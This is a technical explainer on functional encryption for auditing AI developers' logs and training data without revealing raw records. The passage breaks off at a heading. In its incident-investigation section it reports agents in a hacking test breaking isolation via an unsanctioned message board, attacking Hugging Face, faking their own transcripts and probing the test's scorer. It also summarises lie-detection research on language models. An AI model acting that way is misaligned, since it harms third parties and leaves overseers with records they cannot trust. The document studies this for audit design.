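With an inner-product scheme, an auditor can compute only weighted sums of the encrypted values. Suppose a developer sorts one week's sessions into four groups: 9,400 ordinary ones, 310 that a safety filter flagged, 42 that it blocked and 8 that it escalated to staff. The developer encrypts these counts as x = (9400, 310, 42, 8). With a key for the weights y = (0, 0, 1, 1), the auditor gets 42 + 8 = 50, the number of sessions that the filter blocked or escalated.

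Keys for other weights give other facts about the same week. The weights (1, 1, 1, 1) give the total, 9,760 sessions. If a regulator scored a flagged session as 1, a blocked one as 5 and an escalated one as 20, the weights (0, 1, 5, 20) would give a severity score of 680. The weights (0, 0, 0, 1) give only the 8 escalated sessions, but an auditor who also held the first key could subtract 8 from 50 to find the 42 blocked sessions.

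Rates need an extra step because division is not a weighted sum. To calculate that the filter blocked or escalated about 0.5% of sessions, the auditor needs the total number of sessions, either from the developer or from a second key. A developer that treats its weekly traffic as confidential might refuse both but accept a key for the weights (−1, −1, 99, 99), which gives 100 · 50 − 9,760 = −4,760. This is negative, so the rate is below 1%. The auditor also learns the exact value, because a linear scheme can't reveal the sign alone.

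### Which statistics fit

A linear function can express a statistic if it is a sum of numbers, each computed from a single record. The computation for each record can be as complicated as the developer likes, because it happens before encryption. To count filter interventions, for example, the developer assigns 1 to each record in which the filter intervened and 0 to the others. To total the length of the documents, the developer assigns each document its length. For one cell of a histogram, the developer might assign 1 to each session that lasted between 10 and 20 minutes and 0 to the others. A mean is a total divided by a known number of records.

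A linear function cannot directly compute the variance, which measures how widely numbers spread around their mean, because doubling every entry doubles any weighted sum but multiplies the variance by four. If the 42 blocked sessions fell on the seven days of the week as (5, 7, 4, 6, 8, 5, 7), the variance would be about 1.7. If all 42 came on one day, perhaps because of an attack, the total would be the same but the variance would be 216. The developer can therefore also encrypt the squares of the daily counts. For the first example, the squares add up to 264, so the auditor computes 264 ÷ 7 − 6² ≈ 1.7, where 6 is the daily mean.

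A linear function cannot express a maximum. Adding two logs entry by entry also adds their weighted sums, but not necessarily their maxima. For example, (5, 0) and (0, 5) each have a maximum of 5, and so does their sum, (5, 5). An auditor could find the longest session from a histogram of session lengths by locating the nonempty cell for the longest duration, but would need keys to several cells and would learn more than the maximum.

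Finding duplicates in training data requires comparing records with each other, so no number attached to a single record is enough. The developer could compute a short fingerprint of each document and count how many documents share each fingerprint. But a fingerprint that occurs c times accounts for c(c − 1)/2 duplicate pairs, which is quadratic rather than linear in c. Fingerprinting would also miss near-duplicates, because changing a comma completely changes an ordinary fingerprint.

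A linear function is even less able to capture the meaning of a conversation. A weighted sum of word counts can be a crude classifier, but giving "kill" a high weight would flag programmers asking how to kill a process. Before a key can count conversations by meaning, a person or a model must label them, and the key then only adds up the labels.

The developer could carry out any of these calculations itself and encrypt the result. If it did this for every question, every question would become linear, but the encryption would be almost pointless because the auditor would decrypt a number that the developer could have sent unencrypted. The encryption is more useful if the auditor receives detailed encrypted data first and chooses the sums afterwards, when the developer can no longer tailor the data to the question. But the developer must then guess which facts about each record an auditor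 might want.

### Quadratic schemes

Some of these statistics become easier if a key can multiply pairs of encrypted entries before adding them up. In *Simulation Secure Multi-Input Quadratic Functional Encryption*, Alborch Escobar, Canard and Laguillaumie describe a naive way to do this with any linear scheme, which is to encrypt every product of two entries, including the squares, and use a key that weights the products. This takes 16 products for the four weekly counts and about 95 million for a log with one entry for each of the 9,760 sessions.

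More efficient schemes use pairings, operations on certain groups that multiply a number hidden in one exponent by a number hidden in another. The ciphertexts in these schemes grow only in proportion to the number of entries. *Functional Encryption for Quadratic Functions from k-Lin, Revisited* (Wee, 2022) presents such a scheme with constant-size keys. For the seven daily counts, a quadratic key could give 7 · 264 − 42² = 84, which is 49 times the variance, without revealing the weekly total of 42.

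Cubic functions, which multiply three entries, are much harder to support. According to Alborch Escobar and colleagues, no known scheme for them is based on a standard hardness assumption. A compact scheme, combined with a suitable random number generator, would yield indistinguishability obfuscation, which some of the schemes for general circuits rely on.

### One record or a whole table

The computations open to an auditor also depend on what the developer puts into one ciphertext. The four weekly counts take up about 160 bytes in the DDH scheme, at 32 bytes per group element, but the developer has already done the counting. If the developer instead encrypts four entries for every session, with a 1 in the right category and zeros elsewhere, the ciphertext grows to about 1.2 megabytes. A key that repeats the weights (0, 0, 1, 1) for each session still gives 50, and the auditor can also ask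 for the same count for Tuesday alone or for the first thousand sessions.

Encrypting each session in a separate ciphertext would reveal too much to the auditor, although it would be convenient because logs grow all the time. The key for (0, 0, 1, 1) would work on each ciphertext separately, so the auditor would get 9,760 zeros and ones instead of a total and would know exactly which sessions the filter had blocked or escalated.

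*Functional Encryption for Attribute-Weighted Sums from k-Lin* (Abdalla, Gong and Wee, 2020) solves this problem. In its scheme, one ciphertext holds a whole table, and each row i has a public attribute xᵢ and a private value zᵢ. A key for a function f gives the sum of f(xᵢ)·zᵢ over all rows and nothing else about the private values. One intended use is finding the average salary of minority employees with a certain job title. In a deployment log, the attribute might be the country and product, and the private value might be 1 if the filter blocked the session and 0 otherwise. A key whose f is 1 for the coding assistant in Germany and 0 elsewhere would then give the number of those sessions that were blocked.

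The scheme adds a mask to each row so that the auditor can't read single rows, and the masks cancel in the sum. During encryption, the developer picks a random number wᵢ for each row so that all the wᵢ add up to zero. Each key contains its own random number r, and decrypting row i gives f(xᵢ)·zᵢ + wᵢ·r, hidden in an exponent. For example, suppose three rows have the true values 0, 1 and 1, the wᵢ are 5, −2 and −3, and r is 4. The exponents are then 20, −7 and −11, which add up to 2, the true total. Each key needs a fresh r, because if two keys shared the same r, dividing their results for a row would cancel the mask.

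The key's size does not depend on the number of rows, so the same key works for a week with few rows and a week with many. This removes the basic scheme's limit on length. The overhead is moderate, since each row needs five group elements instead of one, given one private number per row and the most compact choice of assumption. As in the DDH scheme, the answer must lie in a small range.

Two other limits matter more for an audit. First, f can filter only on attributes that the developer is willing to show to anyone with the ciphertext. If users' ages are private, counting the minors who had a session blocked requires multiplying two private values, so the developer would have to encrypt that product or use a quadratic scheme. Second, the scheme relies on pairings, which a quantum computer would break, and Abdalla, Gong and Wee left an LWE version as an open problem.

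Their proof gives little more than selective security. They argued that this guarantee is meaningful for medical studies because patients' conditions don't depend, at least in the short run, on what researchers want to calculate. The argument is weaker for chatbot logs, because users can influence them.

### Data from several sources

An auditor may want a total across companies, such as the number of sessions that all major developers combined blocked last week, when no developer wants to reveal its own figure. *Decentralized Multi-Client Functional Encryption for Inner Product* (Chotard et al., 2018) gives the similar example of a financial firm that wants to know the combined profits or sales of companies that trust neither the firm nor each other.

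In two kinds of encryption scheme, each party encrypts its own data separately and one key computes a function of everyone's data. Agrawal, Goyal and Tomida explain in *Multi-Party Functional Encryption* that the two kinds differ in which ciphertexts the key holder can combine. A multi-input scheme allows every combination. In a multi-client scheme, each ciphertext carries a public tag, usually a time period, and the key works only on ciphertexts with the same tag.

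Suppose developer A blocks 42 sessions in week 1 and 60 in week 2, and developer B blocks 15 and 20. With a multi-client scheme, a key for the sum gives 57 for week 1 and 80 for week 2. With a multi-input scheme, the auditor can also add A's second week to B's first and get 75. Subtracting 57 from 75 shows that A's figure rose by 18, which can't be worked out from the weekly totals. Developers would therefore want tags for regular reports.

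In a construction that Nguyen, Pointcheval and Schädlich describe in *Decentralized Multi-Client Functional Encryption with Strong Security*, the tags work through masks that cancel. Each party's mask is a number computed from the tag, multiplied by a secret share, and the shares add up to zero. If the shares are 3 and −3 and the number for week 1 is 10, the masks are 30 and −30 and disappear from the sum. If B's ciphertext comes from week 2 and that week's number is 7, its mask is −21 and the sum is off by 9. (In the real scheme the numbers are enormous and sit in exponents, so the auditor can't correct for the error.)

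Each developer must keep its encryption key private in these schemes. If the auditor could encrypt on B's behalf, it could enter zero for B and read A's figure. A developer also creates a problem if it corrects its weekly report and encrypts it again under the same tag, because the auditor can then combine both versions with the other companies' data. Chotard and colleagues made users responsible for never reusing a tag, while the security proof of Nguyen and colleagues covers repeated tags.

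*Multi-Input Functional Encryption for Inner Products* (2019) converts any known single-input scheme for inner products into a multi-input one without pairings, so versions based on DDH or LWE exist. Attribute-weighted sums also extend to several parties. In the version that Abdalla, Gong and Wee sketch, hospitals or colleges each hold part of a table, and if some of them collude with a key holder, the group learns only the sum over the rest. With only two developers, if one colludes with the key holder, they learn the other's sum, so the total protects companies only if several take part.

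### What regulators and investigators ask

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, and can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly. Several of the items are close to weighted sums:

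| Item in the template | Calculation | What a linear key could do |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the text, image, audio and video data, each in one of three broad ranges | A total, then a comparison | Give the exact total, which is more than the template asks for |
| Public datasets larger than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data | A total per dataset, then a comparison | Show which side of 3% a dataset falls on, plus an exact number |
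| The top 10% of scraped internet domains by amount of content | A total per domain, then a ranking | Give the totals but not the ranking |
| Whether the company trained on user data or synthetic data | A count, then a check for zero | Give the count |
| Names of crawlers and large datasets, types of content, measures against illegal material | None | Nothing |

The numeric items all end in a comparison because the European Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. It does not require the exact mix of sources, and it accepts a range as wide as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) for the size of the text data. A linear key reveals the exact figure behind each range, which the Commission let companies keep secret. Companies might accept this if only the AI Office held the key, but not as a way to produce the public summary.

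A linear key would suit a more specific request, about a single domain. For domains outside the published list, the Commission recommends that companies voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a given domain and trained on its content. If the developer encrypted a vector listing the amount of text from each domain, a key with a 1 for the requested domain and 0s elsewhere would give the answer. At 32 bytes per entry, the encrypted vector would take 320 megabytes for ten million domains. The answer would not cover copies of the same work on other websites.

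Incident investigations are less predictable than regular reports. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Both figures are simple sums once each agent has a label, but most of the investigation consisted of producing those labels.

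Some of the labelling was mechanical. OpenAI looked for agents that used the message board by searching its transcripts for the name of the storage area that held it, and found 1,196 matching transcripts. A developer could run such a search on every transcript, encrypt a 1 for each match and let an auditor add them up. Identifying the attackers took more judgment. METR had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and look for attacks on Hugging Face or activity clearly instrumental to them.

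Even counting the messages required comparing records. The storage area contained about 1.2 million entries beginning with the letters that agents used to mark their messages, but the vast majority were fragments of files. The investigators pieced these together into about 6,000 files and counted some 63,000 other messages. A key that added up entries would have given about 1.2 million, because deciding which fragments belong together, like finding duplicates, requires comparing one record with another.

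The investigators also learned what to count by reading transcripts. METR's first automated search for deception missed that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts to make it look as if they had run a different command. The team came across examples during follow-up work and added a search for tampering, which found at least 96 successful cases. Nobody could have requested a key for that total at the start, because nobody knew the category existed.

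The agents' motives would be even harder to express as a linear function. METR concluded from the agents' messages and reasoning that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. One classifier that METR used to sort messages by purpose could not reliably separate attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with transcripts, so the team merged the two categories.

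Linear keys would be more useful after an investigation like this than during it. Once investigators have defined unsanctioned communication or transcript tampering, a developer could run the same classifiers on each month's transcripts and encrypt the labels. An auditor could then use a linear key to check whether the totals rise.

### How much data an audit needs

If an auditor only gets sums, it matters whether more data can make up for less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this for three audit tasks by training small neural networks to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model's internals the auditor could see, how many of the model's responses it could study (the "data"), and how large the auditor's own network was. The experiments did not include training data or deployment logs, though they suggest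 that others could extend the method to both.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. On 1,650 small classifiers, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for auditors with moderately large networks. Seeing more of the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the outputs already contain what the auditor needs, and the main limit on accuracy is the number of queries behind each average.

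An auditor can also use a linear key to compute a fairness gap. If the log contains 50 predictions for each group, the key gives one group's predictions a weight of 1 and the other's a weight of −1, and the auditor divides the result by 50. An encrypted log could cover millions of predictions instead of a hundred, provided the developer recorded which group each person belonged to. But the two groups of real users may differ in other ways, which an auditor could control for by writing test queries instead.

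The other two tasks depended much more on access. In one, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's response to a query with its response to a different input. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the auditor did no better than chance, however many responses it studied. The auditor could not detect the swap from any sum over such predictions, because each false response looks like a real one.

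The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal layers, the auditor scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. More data helped, but on average it did not fully replace access.

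These detectors did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and training on more transcripts often made the result slightly worse. If a developer used such a detector to label its log, the auditor's total could be badly wrong once the model began producing new kinds of lies.

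## What the answers reveal when keys or ciphertexts multiply

For the weekly log, the security proofs guarantee that an auditor with a key for the weights (0, 0, 1, 1) learns only 50, the number of blocked or escalated sessions, from the ciphertext. The proofs don't cover whether 50 is harmless to reveal, which depends on what other answers the auditor can combine with it and what the auditor already knows.

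### Keys add up

If the auditor also gets a key for (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives the number of blocked sessions (42), they can subtract to get the number of escalated ones (8), although nobody issued a key for that figure. More generally, keys for y and z give x·y and x·z, so the auditor can compute a(x·y) + b(x·z) for any numbers a and b, which is the same answer a key for the weights ay + bz would give.

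In the DDH scheme, the keys themselves combine in this way. In the toy run, the master secret key was (4, 7) and the functional key for (2, 1) was 15. A key for (1, 1) would be 4 + 7 = 11. Subtracting 11 from 15 gives 4, the key for (1, 0), which decrypts the first entry of every ciphertext made under that public key. It is also the first number in the master secret key, and 11 − 4 = 7 is the second. An auditor with these two keys can therefore make any other key without asking the authority.

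A longer vector takes more keys, as many as it has entries, and they must be independent, meaning that no key is a combination of the others. Four are enough for the weekly log:

| Weights | Answer | What the auditor can now work out |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 50 | Blocked and escalated sessions together |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 42 | 50 − 42 = 8 escalated |
| (0, 1, 5, 20) | 680 | 680 − 5·42 − 20·8 = 310 flagged |
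| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 9,760 | 9,760 − 310 − 42 − 8 = 9,400 ordinary |

Abdalla and colleagues pointed this out when they published the first scheme in 2015, and called it "inherent to the functionality itself". No scheme can fix it, because correct answers to enough independent questions reveal the data. The same is true of functional encryption for general circuits, where someone could collect one key for each bit of the record. Abdalla and colleagues compare asking for security against such a person to asking for it against someone who holds the master secret key.

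Counting keys is not a reliable safeguard, because an auditor who knows what the data look like can sometimes recover them with far fewer keys. In *Privacy Preserving Data Classification using Inner-product Functional Encryption*, Ligier, Carpov and colleagues took a vector of 16 zeros and ones and four sets of random weights between 0 and 99. The answers, each a weighted sum of the vector's entries, were 460, 334, 502 and 400. Infinitely many whole-number vectors fit those answers, but only one consists of zeros and ones, and a computer found it in seconds by trying the possibilities.

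A single key can reveal the whole log if someone chooses the weights cleverly. With the weights (1, 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹²), the weekly log gives 8,004,203,109,400. Splitting this number into groups of four digits from the right gives the four values in the log, 9400, 0310, 0042 and 8. The search for the discrete logarithm would take only a few million steps. A key authority therefore has to look at the weights in each request and the likely range of the data, because checking whether a new key is independent of the old ones would not have caught this key.

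### Auditors who compare notes

The two keys that exposed the 8 escalated sessions could also belong to two different auditors. One might check safety filters for a regulator and hold the key for (0, 0, 1, 1), while the other checks complaints about wrongly blocked users and holds the key for (0, 0, 1, 0). Even in a secure scheme, if they pool their keys, they can learn every combination of their answers, including the 8.

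The auditors don't have to share keys, because they need only the numbers 50 and 42, which they could exchange by email or print in separate reports. If the developer's own transparency report gave the number of blocked sessions, the first auditor could do the subtraction alone. The scheme in *Traceable Inner Product Functional Encryption* can identify at least one of the users who pooled their keys to build an illicit decoder, but it can't trace shared answers, because a number doesn't identify the key that produced it. When deciding what to permit, the key authority would do best to assume that each auditor knows the other auditors' answers and any relevant public information.

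### One key, many ciphertexts

Even an auditor with one key gets a new answer from every new ciphertext. *Functional Encryption with Oblivious Helper* (Dupont and Pointcheval, 2017) stresses that in the basic schemes, a functional key works on an unlimited number of ciphertexts. It works on one person's record just as it does on a month's total. If a developer also keeps a table for each business customer, with the same four columns and encrypted under the same public key, the auditor's key will give the number of blocked or escalated sessions for every customer whose ciphertext the auditor obtains.

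Corrections leak information more subtly. Suppose a user asks the developer to delete their data, and the developer removes the user's 14 sessions and encrypts the week's table again. The auditor's key gives 50 on the old ciphertext and 49 on the new one, so the auditor learns that one of the user's sessions was blocked or escalated. The masks in the scheme for attribute-weighted sums would not prevent this, because they hide single rows within a table and the auditor is comparing two tables. Time tags would not prevent it either, because they only stop an auditor from mixing different developers' periods.

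A developer can avoid the first problem by using a separate public key for each kind of table, but must then issue and manage more keys. The second problem is harder to avoid unless the developer never encrypts a corrected log for an auditor who has the original.

### How much researchers recovered from the answers

Ligier and colleagues also built a program that works on much larger inputs than the example's 16 zeros and ones. It reads handwritten digits from encrypted images of 784 pixels, and each key gives one weighted sum of the pixels. With ten keys, one per digit, the program picked the digit with the highest sum and misread 13.9% of the images. When they fed the same ten sums into a second, unencrypted classifier, the error fell to 7.3%. With 30 keys, it fell to 4.4%.

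The second classifier improved on the simple rule because the sums contain more information than the rule uses. Someone could also use that extra information to learn about the handwriting instead of the digit. Ligier and colleagues recognised this risk but left measuring it to later work. The same four researchers returned to it in *Information Leakage Analysis of Inner-Product Functional Encryption Based Data Classification* (2017) and in *Illuminating the Dark or how to recover what should not be seen* (Carpov, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020).

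The 2020 experiments compared two attackers, each a neural network trained to reconstruct the hidden input. One received only the program's final verdict, for example that the image shows a 4. The other also received the intermediate sums that the keys produced. Today's practical schemes reveal these sums because they can't run a whole classifier on encrypted data. The experiments covered linear and quadratic functions, with one to ten keys. They required no encryption, since the attack uses only the answers that a secure scheme is supposed to give.

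On the handwritten digits, a single key gave the second attacker practically no advantage. With five keys, the first attacker's error in reconstructing the pixels was 1.11 to 1.5 times the second attacker's, depending on the digit. With ten keys, the best reconstructions showed the writer's strokes and style. An auditor would need 784 independent keys to solve for every pixel exactly, but a recognisable picture took only about 1% as many. Quadratic functions leaked about as much as linear ones, and the number of keys affected the leakage more than the kind of key did.

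The other dataset contained census records for about 50,000 people, and the program had to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. With six to ten keys, an attacker could tell with very high confidence that a given person was male, as 67% of the people in the data were. The extra keys reduced privacy but barely improved the income prediction. Carpov and colleagues also tried to infer race, but warn that the results for the smallest groups should be interpreted with care because the data contained so few of their members.

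These figures are lower bounds, because a better attacker might recover more. But each answer in the experiments concerned one image or one person, whereas a total over 9,760 sessions combines data from many people. A count between zero and a million also contains at most 20 bits of information, however the auditor analyses it. The experiments are therefore most relevant to keys that auditors can apply to single records. A developer might be tempted to allow such keys so that auditors can classify conversations themselves instead of trusting the developer's labels.

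### A helper that limits the number of answers

Dupont and Pointcheval address this by requiring a second party for decryption, an online server they call the oblivious helper. The developer adds a layer of encryption under the helper's public key. The functional key removes the usual masks but leaves this layer on the answer, and only the helper can remove it. The helper can then stop removing the layer once an auditor has received, say, three answers from the same log.

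The helper doesn't learn the answer, because the auditor adds a random number to it while everything is still encrypted. If the answer is 50 and the random number is 7,000, the helper removes its layer of encryption from 7,050, and the auditor then subtracts the 7,000. In the real protocol, the numbers sit in exponents and the random number is enormous. The auditor also proves that the request comes from a key the authority signed, without showing which key. This stops auditors from submitting a key they made by subtracting two others. The helper proves that it decrypted correctly.

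If the helper colludes with an auditor, the log still has the ordinary protection of functional encryption, because the helper's secret key opens only the extra layer. A limit for each ciphertext is safer than a limit for each auditor, because colluding auditors can pool their allowances.

Dupont and Pointcheval also let the auditor ask whether an answer lies in a certain interval without learning the answer. A linear key revealed the exact figure of −4,760 in the earlier check that the filter blocked or escalated fewer than 1% of sessions. With the helper, the auditor can instead ask whether the figure lies between −9,760 and −1 and learn only that it does. The broad size ranges in the European Commission's template would suit such a test, provided the developer records sizes in billions of tokens to keep the intervals short. The helper must limit the number of questions, because an auditor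 who kept halving the interval could find the exact figure among 9,760 possible values in 14 questions.

The costs are considerable:

- The helper must be online whenever an auditor wants an answer, and it can refuse.
- Each question includes about one number for every entry in the log. This comes to less than a kilobyte for four weekly counts but about 32 megabytes for a log of a million entries.
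- The helper's work on an interval test grows in proportion to the length of the interval.
- The scheme relies on pairings, so a quantum computer could break it.

A more basic weakness is that the helper counts questions without seeing them. It can't distinguish the two questions whose answers exposed the 8 escalated sessions from a thousand repetitions of one question, which would reveal nothing beyond the first answer. To do that, it would need to know the weights, which the protocol deliberately hides from it.

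### Access policies

A developer can also restrict which keys work on which ciphertexts. *Inner-Product Functional Encryption with Fine-Grained Access Control* (Abdalla, Catalano and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the "fragile and potentially dangerous nature" of functional encryption may explain why it has so few convincing applications, since every new key leaks information. In the paper's schemes, each ciphertext has an access policy, and each key has attributes as well as weights. A key reveals x·y if its attributes satisfy the policy and nothing otherwise.

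The developer could mark the weekly table "safety audit" and the customer tables "billing". The safety auditor's key for (0, 0, 1, 1) would then give 50 on the weekly table and fail on every customer's table.

Two auditors could together defeat a seemingly simpler design, which encrypts the log with an ordinary inner-product scheme and wraps the result in attribute-based encryption. Suppose a second auditor holds a key for (0, 0, 1, 0) that the authority meant for billing data only. The safety auditor is allowed to open the wrapper around the weekly table and can pass the inner ciphertext to the second auditor, whose key then gives 42. In the 2020 schemes, a key's attributes and weights are inseparable, so the second key stays useless on the weekly table whatever help its owner gets.

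*SACfe*, a later scheme by Dowerah, Dutta and colleagues, addresses a similar danger. Each key has one part for the policy and one for the weights, and someone with two keys might try to swap the parts. The scheme therefore puts random numbers into both parts, and these numbers add up to zero only if the parts come from the same key. It also hides the attributes and the weights from whoever decrypts, and its designers have implemented it in C.

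Policies add little computation, according to Abdalla and colleagues, but the 2020 schemes with rich policies need pairings. The lattice versions check only for a single identity, such as an auditor's name. *Decentralized Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Inner-Product Functional Encryption* (2025) uses lattices for schemes in which several independent authorities issue the keys.

A policy doesn't limit what the keys that satisfy it reveal together. Enough of them still reveal the whole vector, and two safety auditors with different weights can still subtract one answer from the other. A policy mainly reduces the number of people whose keys the authority has to consider together.

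### Noise

The remaining remedy is to make every answer slightly wrong. Differential privacy sets a limit on how much one entry in a database can affect the published answer. Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis (2025), in *Enhancing Noisy Functional Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, give the usual definition. A randomised calculation f is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases X and X′ that differ in one entry and any set S of possible answers,

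Pr[f(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, no answer may be more than e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely with a particular session in the log as without it. A count meets this limit if we add a random whole number whose most likely value is zero and whose probability is divided by 1.65 with each step away from zero. The typical error (the standard deviation) is then about 2.8. The auditor might get 53 and 40 instead of 50 and 42, and would calculate 13 escalated sessions instead of 8.

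The same noise matters much more for small counts than for large ones:

| Sessions | True count | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9,760 | 0.03% |
| Flagged | 310 | 0.9% |
| Blocked | 42 | 7% |
| Escalated | 8 | 35% |

This is a problem for safety audits, because the events that matter most may be the rarest. The noise also doesn't keep a developer's total traffic confidential, since the auditor learns that figure almost exactly.

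The auditor must not be able to remove the noise. In noisy functional encryption, the key authority builds the noise into the functional key, so decryption gives only x·y plus the noise. The noise acts like a weight on an extra entry that always equals 1. In the basic scheme, an auditor needs to know all the weights to decrypt and could therefore subtract the noise, so noisy schemes need a way to hide it.

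Because the noise is part of the key, using the same key on two ciphertexts would add the same error to both answers. An auditor who got 53 before the deletion and 52 after it would again learn that the deleted user had one blocked or escalated session. DyNo, the scheme Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis propose, allows each data holder to encrypt only once under each label, such as a month or the name of a study, so a developer could not encrypt a corrected week under the old label. Continuous monitoring would need new keys for new labels.

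DyNo takes milliseconds where comparable schemes take seconds or hours. Its security depends only on a pseudorandom function, a standard tool for generating random-looking numbers from a secret key, and not on DDH or LWE.

Encryption slightly weakens the guarantee of differential privacy. The usual definition holds even against someone with unlimited computing power, but such a person could break the encryption and read the log. An abstract published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024) therefore argues for computational differential privacy, which protects only against attackers with realistic computing power. The paper proves that a functional encryption scheme achieves this for many queries to one database if the scheme satisfies the simulation-based definition of security and its answers are differentially private.

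Auditors could average the noise away by asking the same question repeatedly, so the noise has to cover the whole series of questions. The values of ε add up across keys. If the key authority sets a total budget of 1 for the weekly log, it can issue two keys at ε = 0.5 each and must then refuse all further requests from any auditor. A person who uses the chatbot every week appears in 52 weekly logs a year. With one key per week at ε = 0.5, that person's total is 26, and e^26 is about 200 billion, so the guarantee for the whole year would be practically worthless.

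Protecting people instead of sessions also requires more noise. If one person could account for up to 20 blocked or escalated sessions in a week, the noise needed to hide that person's presence at ε = 0.5 would produce a typical error of about 57, which is more than the true count of 50.

The developer could instead randomise each record before encrypting it, a method called local differential privacy. Nobody would then have to manage hidden noise in the keys, but the errors would be much larger. At ε = 0.5, the developer would have to flip about 38% of the marks that show whether the filter blocked or escalated a session. Even after correcting for the flips, an auditor's count would typically be off by about 196 sessions.

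For some audit questions, no amount of noise is acceptable. A rightsholder may ask whether a developer trained on one book, which is a single entry in the training data, and differential privacy is designed to hide whether any single entry is present. Differential privacy would work better for a website with thousands of pages, because an error of two or three pages would not hide whether the developer had used the site.

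## How one auditor's access is revoked

The basic inner-product schemes have no way to revoke a key. If an auditor's contract ends in June, their key for the weights (0, 0, 1, 1) will still reveal the number of blocked or escalated sessions in December's logs.

The auditor needs December's ciphertexts, so the simplest remedy is to stop sending them. But if the ciphertexts sit in a shared archive or another auditor forwards a copy, the auditor can still get them, and the old key itself has to stop working.

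Some revocation schemes cut off an auditor altogether, while others can withdraw a single function, so that an auditor whose job has narrowed can no longer count escalated sessions but can still count blocked ones. In direct revocation, the developer names the excluded key holders each time it encrypts a log. In indirect revocation, an authority updates the keys of everyone except the excluded holders, so the developer needs no list. Some schemes protect only logs that the developer encrypts after the revocation, while others also protect logs already in storage.

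### Starting again with new keys

The crude method is to run setup again. The key authority publishes a new public key and issues new functional keys to every auditor except the revoked one, whose old keys don't work on anything encrypted from then on. For ten auditors with twenty functions each, the authority would issue 200 keys, totaling 6.4 kilobytes in the DDH version. The new public key is larger, about 32 megabytes for a log with a million entries, but the developer needs to download it only once per revocation. An authority could also rerun setup on a schedule, say every quarter, so that an auditor's access lapses unless someone renews it.

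If the developer still has the old logs in readable form, it can encrypt them again under the new key and delete the old ciphertexts. Someone would then have to check that it encrypted the same records.

*Inner-product Functional Encryption with Fine-grained Revocation for Flexible EHR Sharing* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme designed to avoid such restarts. The scheme is for electronic health records stored in the cloud, where patients no longer control them. An AI developer with a handful of auditors can restart with fairly little work, so a more sophisticated scheme would have to improve on that.

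Revocation fails against colluding users if the authority leaves the functional keys alone and changes only the key to an outer layer of ordinary encryption around each log. Cini, Ramacher and colleagues (2024) point out in *(Inner-Product) Functional Encryption with Updatable Ciphertexts* that with this kind of layering, one user can remove the outer layer for another. Wrapping a log in attribute-based encryption fails for the same reason.

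### Shutting out readers of a message

*Efficient Public Trace and Revoke from Standard Assumptions* (Agrawal, Bhattacherjee and colleagues, 2017) combines inner-product functional encryption with revocation, but for a different purpose. Its trace-and-revoke system is designed for companies that distribute films or other content. If some subscribers build a pirate decoder from their keys, the company identifies at least one culprit and encrypts later content so that the culprit's key cannot decrypt it.

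Each user has a public random vector and a functional key for that vector. To exclude certain users, the company finds a vector v whose inner product with each of their vectors is zero. It then multiplies v by the message and encrypts the result. Suppose users A, B and C have the vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the company wants to send the number 6 to everyone except A. It can choose v = (2, −1) and encrypt 6v = (12, −6).

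| User | User's vector · v | Result of decryption | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | None, since 0 ÷ 0 has no value |
| B | 5 | 30 | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 |

Anyone can compute the second column, because the vectors and the list of excluded users are public. A's key gives zero whatever the message is. The vectors must have more entries than there are excluded users, so that a suitable v always exists. In the real system, the numbers are so large that a user not on the list almost never gets zero by chance.

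To find out whose key is in a pirate decoder, the company sends it test ciphertexts that decrypt to one message with some suspects' keys and to another message with the rest. It moves suspects one at a time from the first group to the second. If the decoder's behaviour changes when B moves, the decoder must contain B's key, because nobody without that key can distinguish the ciphertexts made before and after the move. The test uses no secrets, so an outsider can run it.

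The designers must fix in advance the maximum number of excluded users, r, and the maximum number of colluding traitors, t. Ciphertexts and keys grow in proportion to r + t. In an earlier system built from general functional encryption, ciphertexts grew at least as fast as (r + t)^5.

This system protects whole messages, which is a problem for an audit. The functional keys serve only to deliver the message, and everyone who can decrypt gets all of it. If the message were a deployment log, the auditor would get the whole log or nothing.

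### Revoking the right to compute

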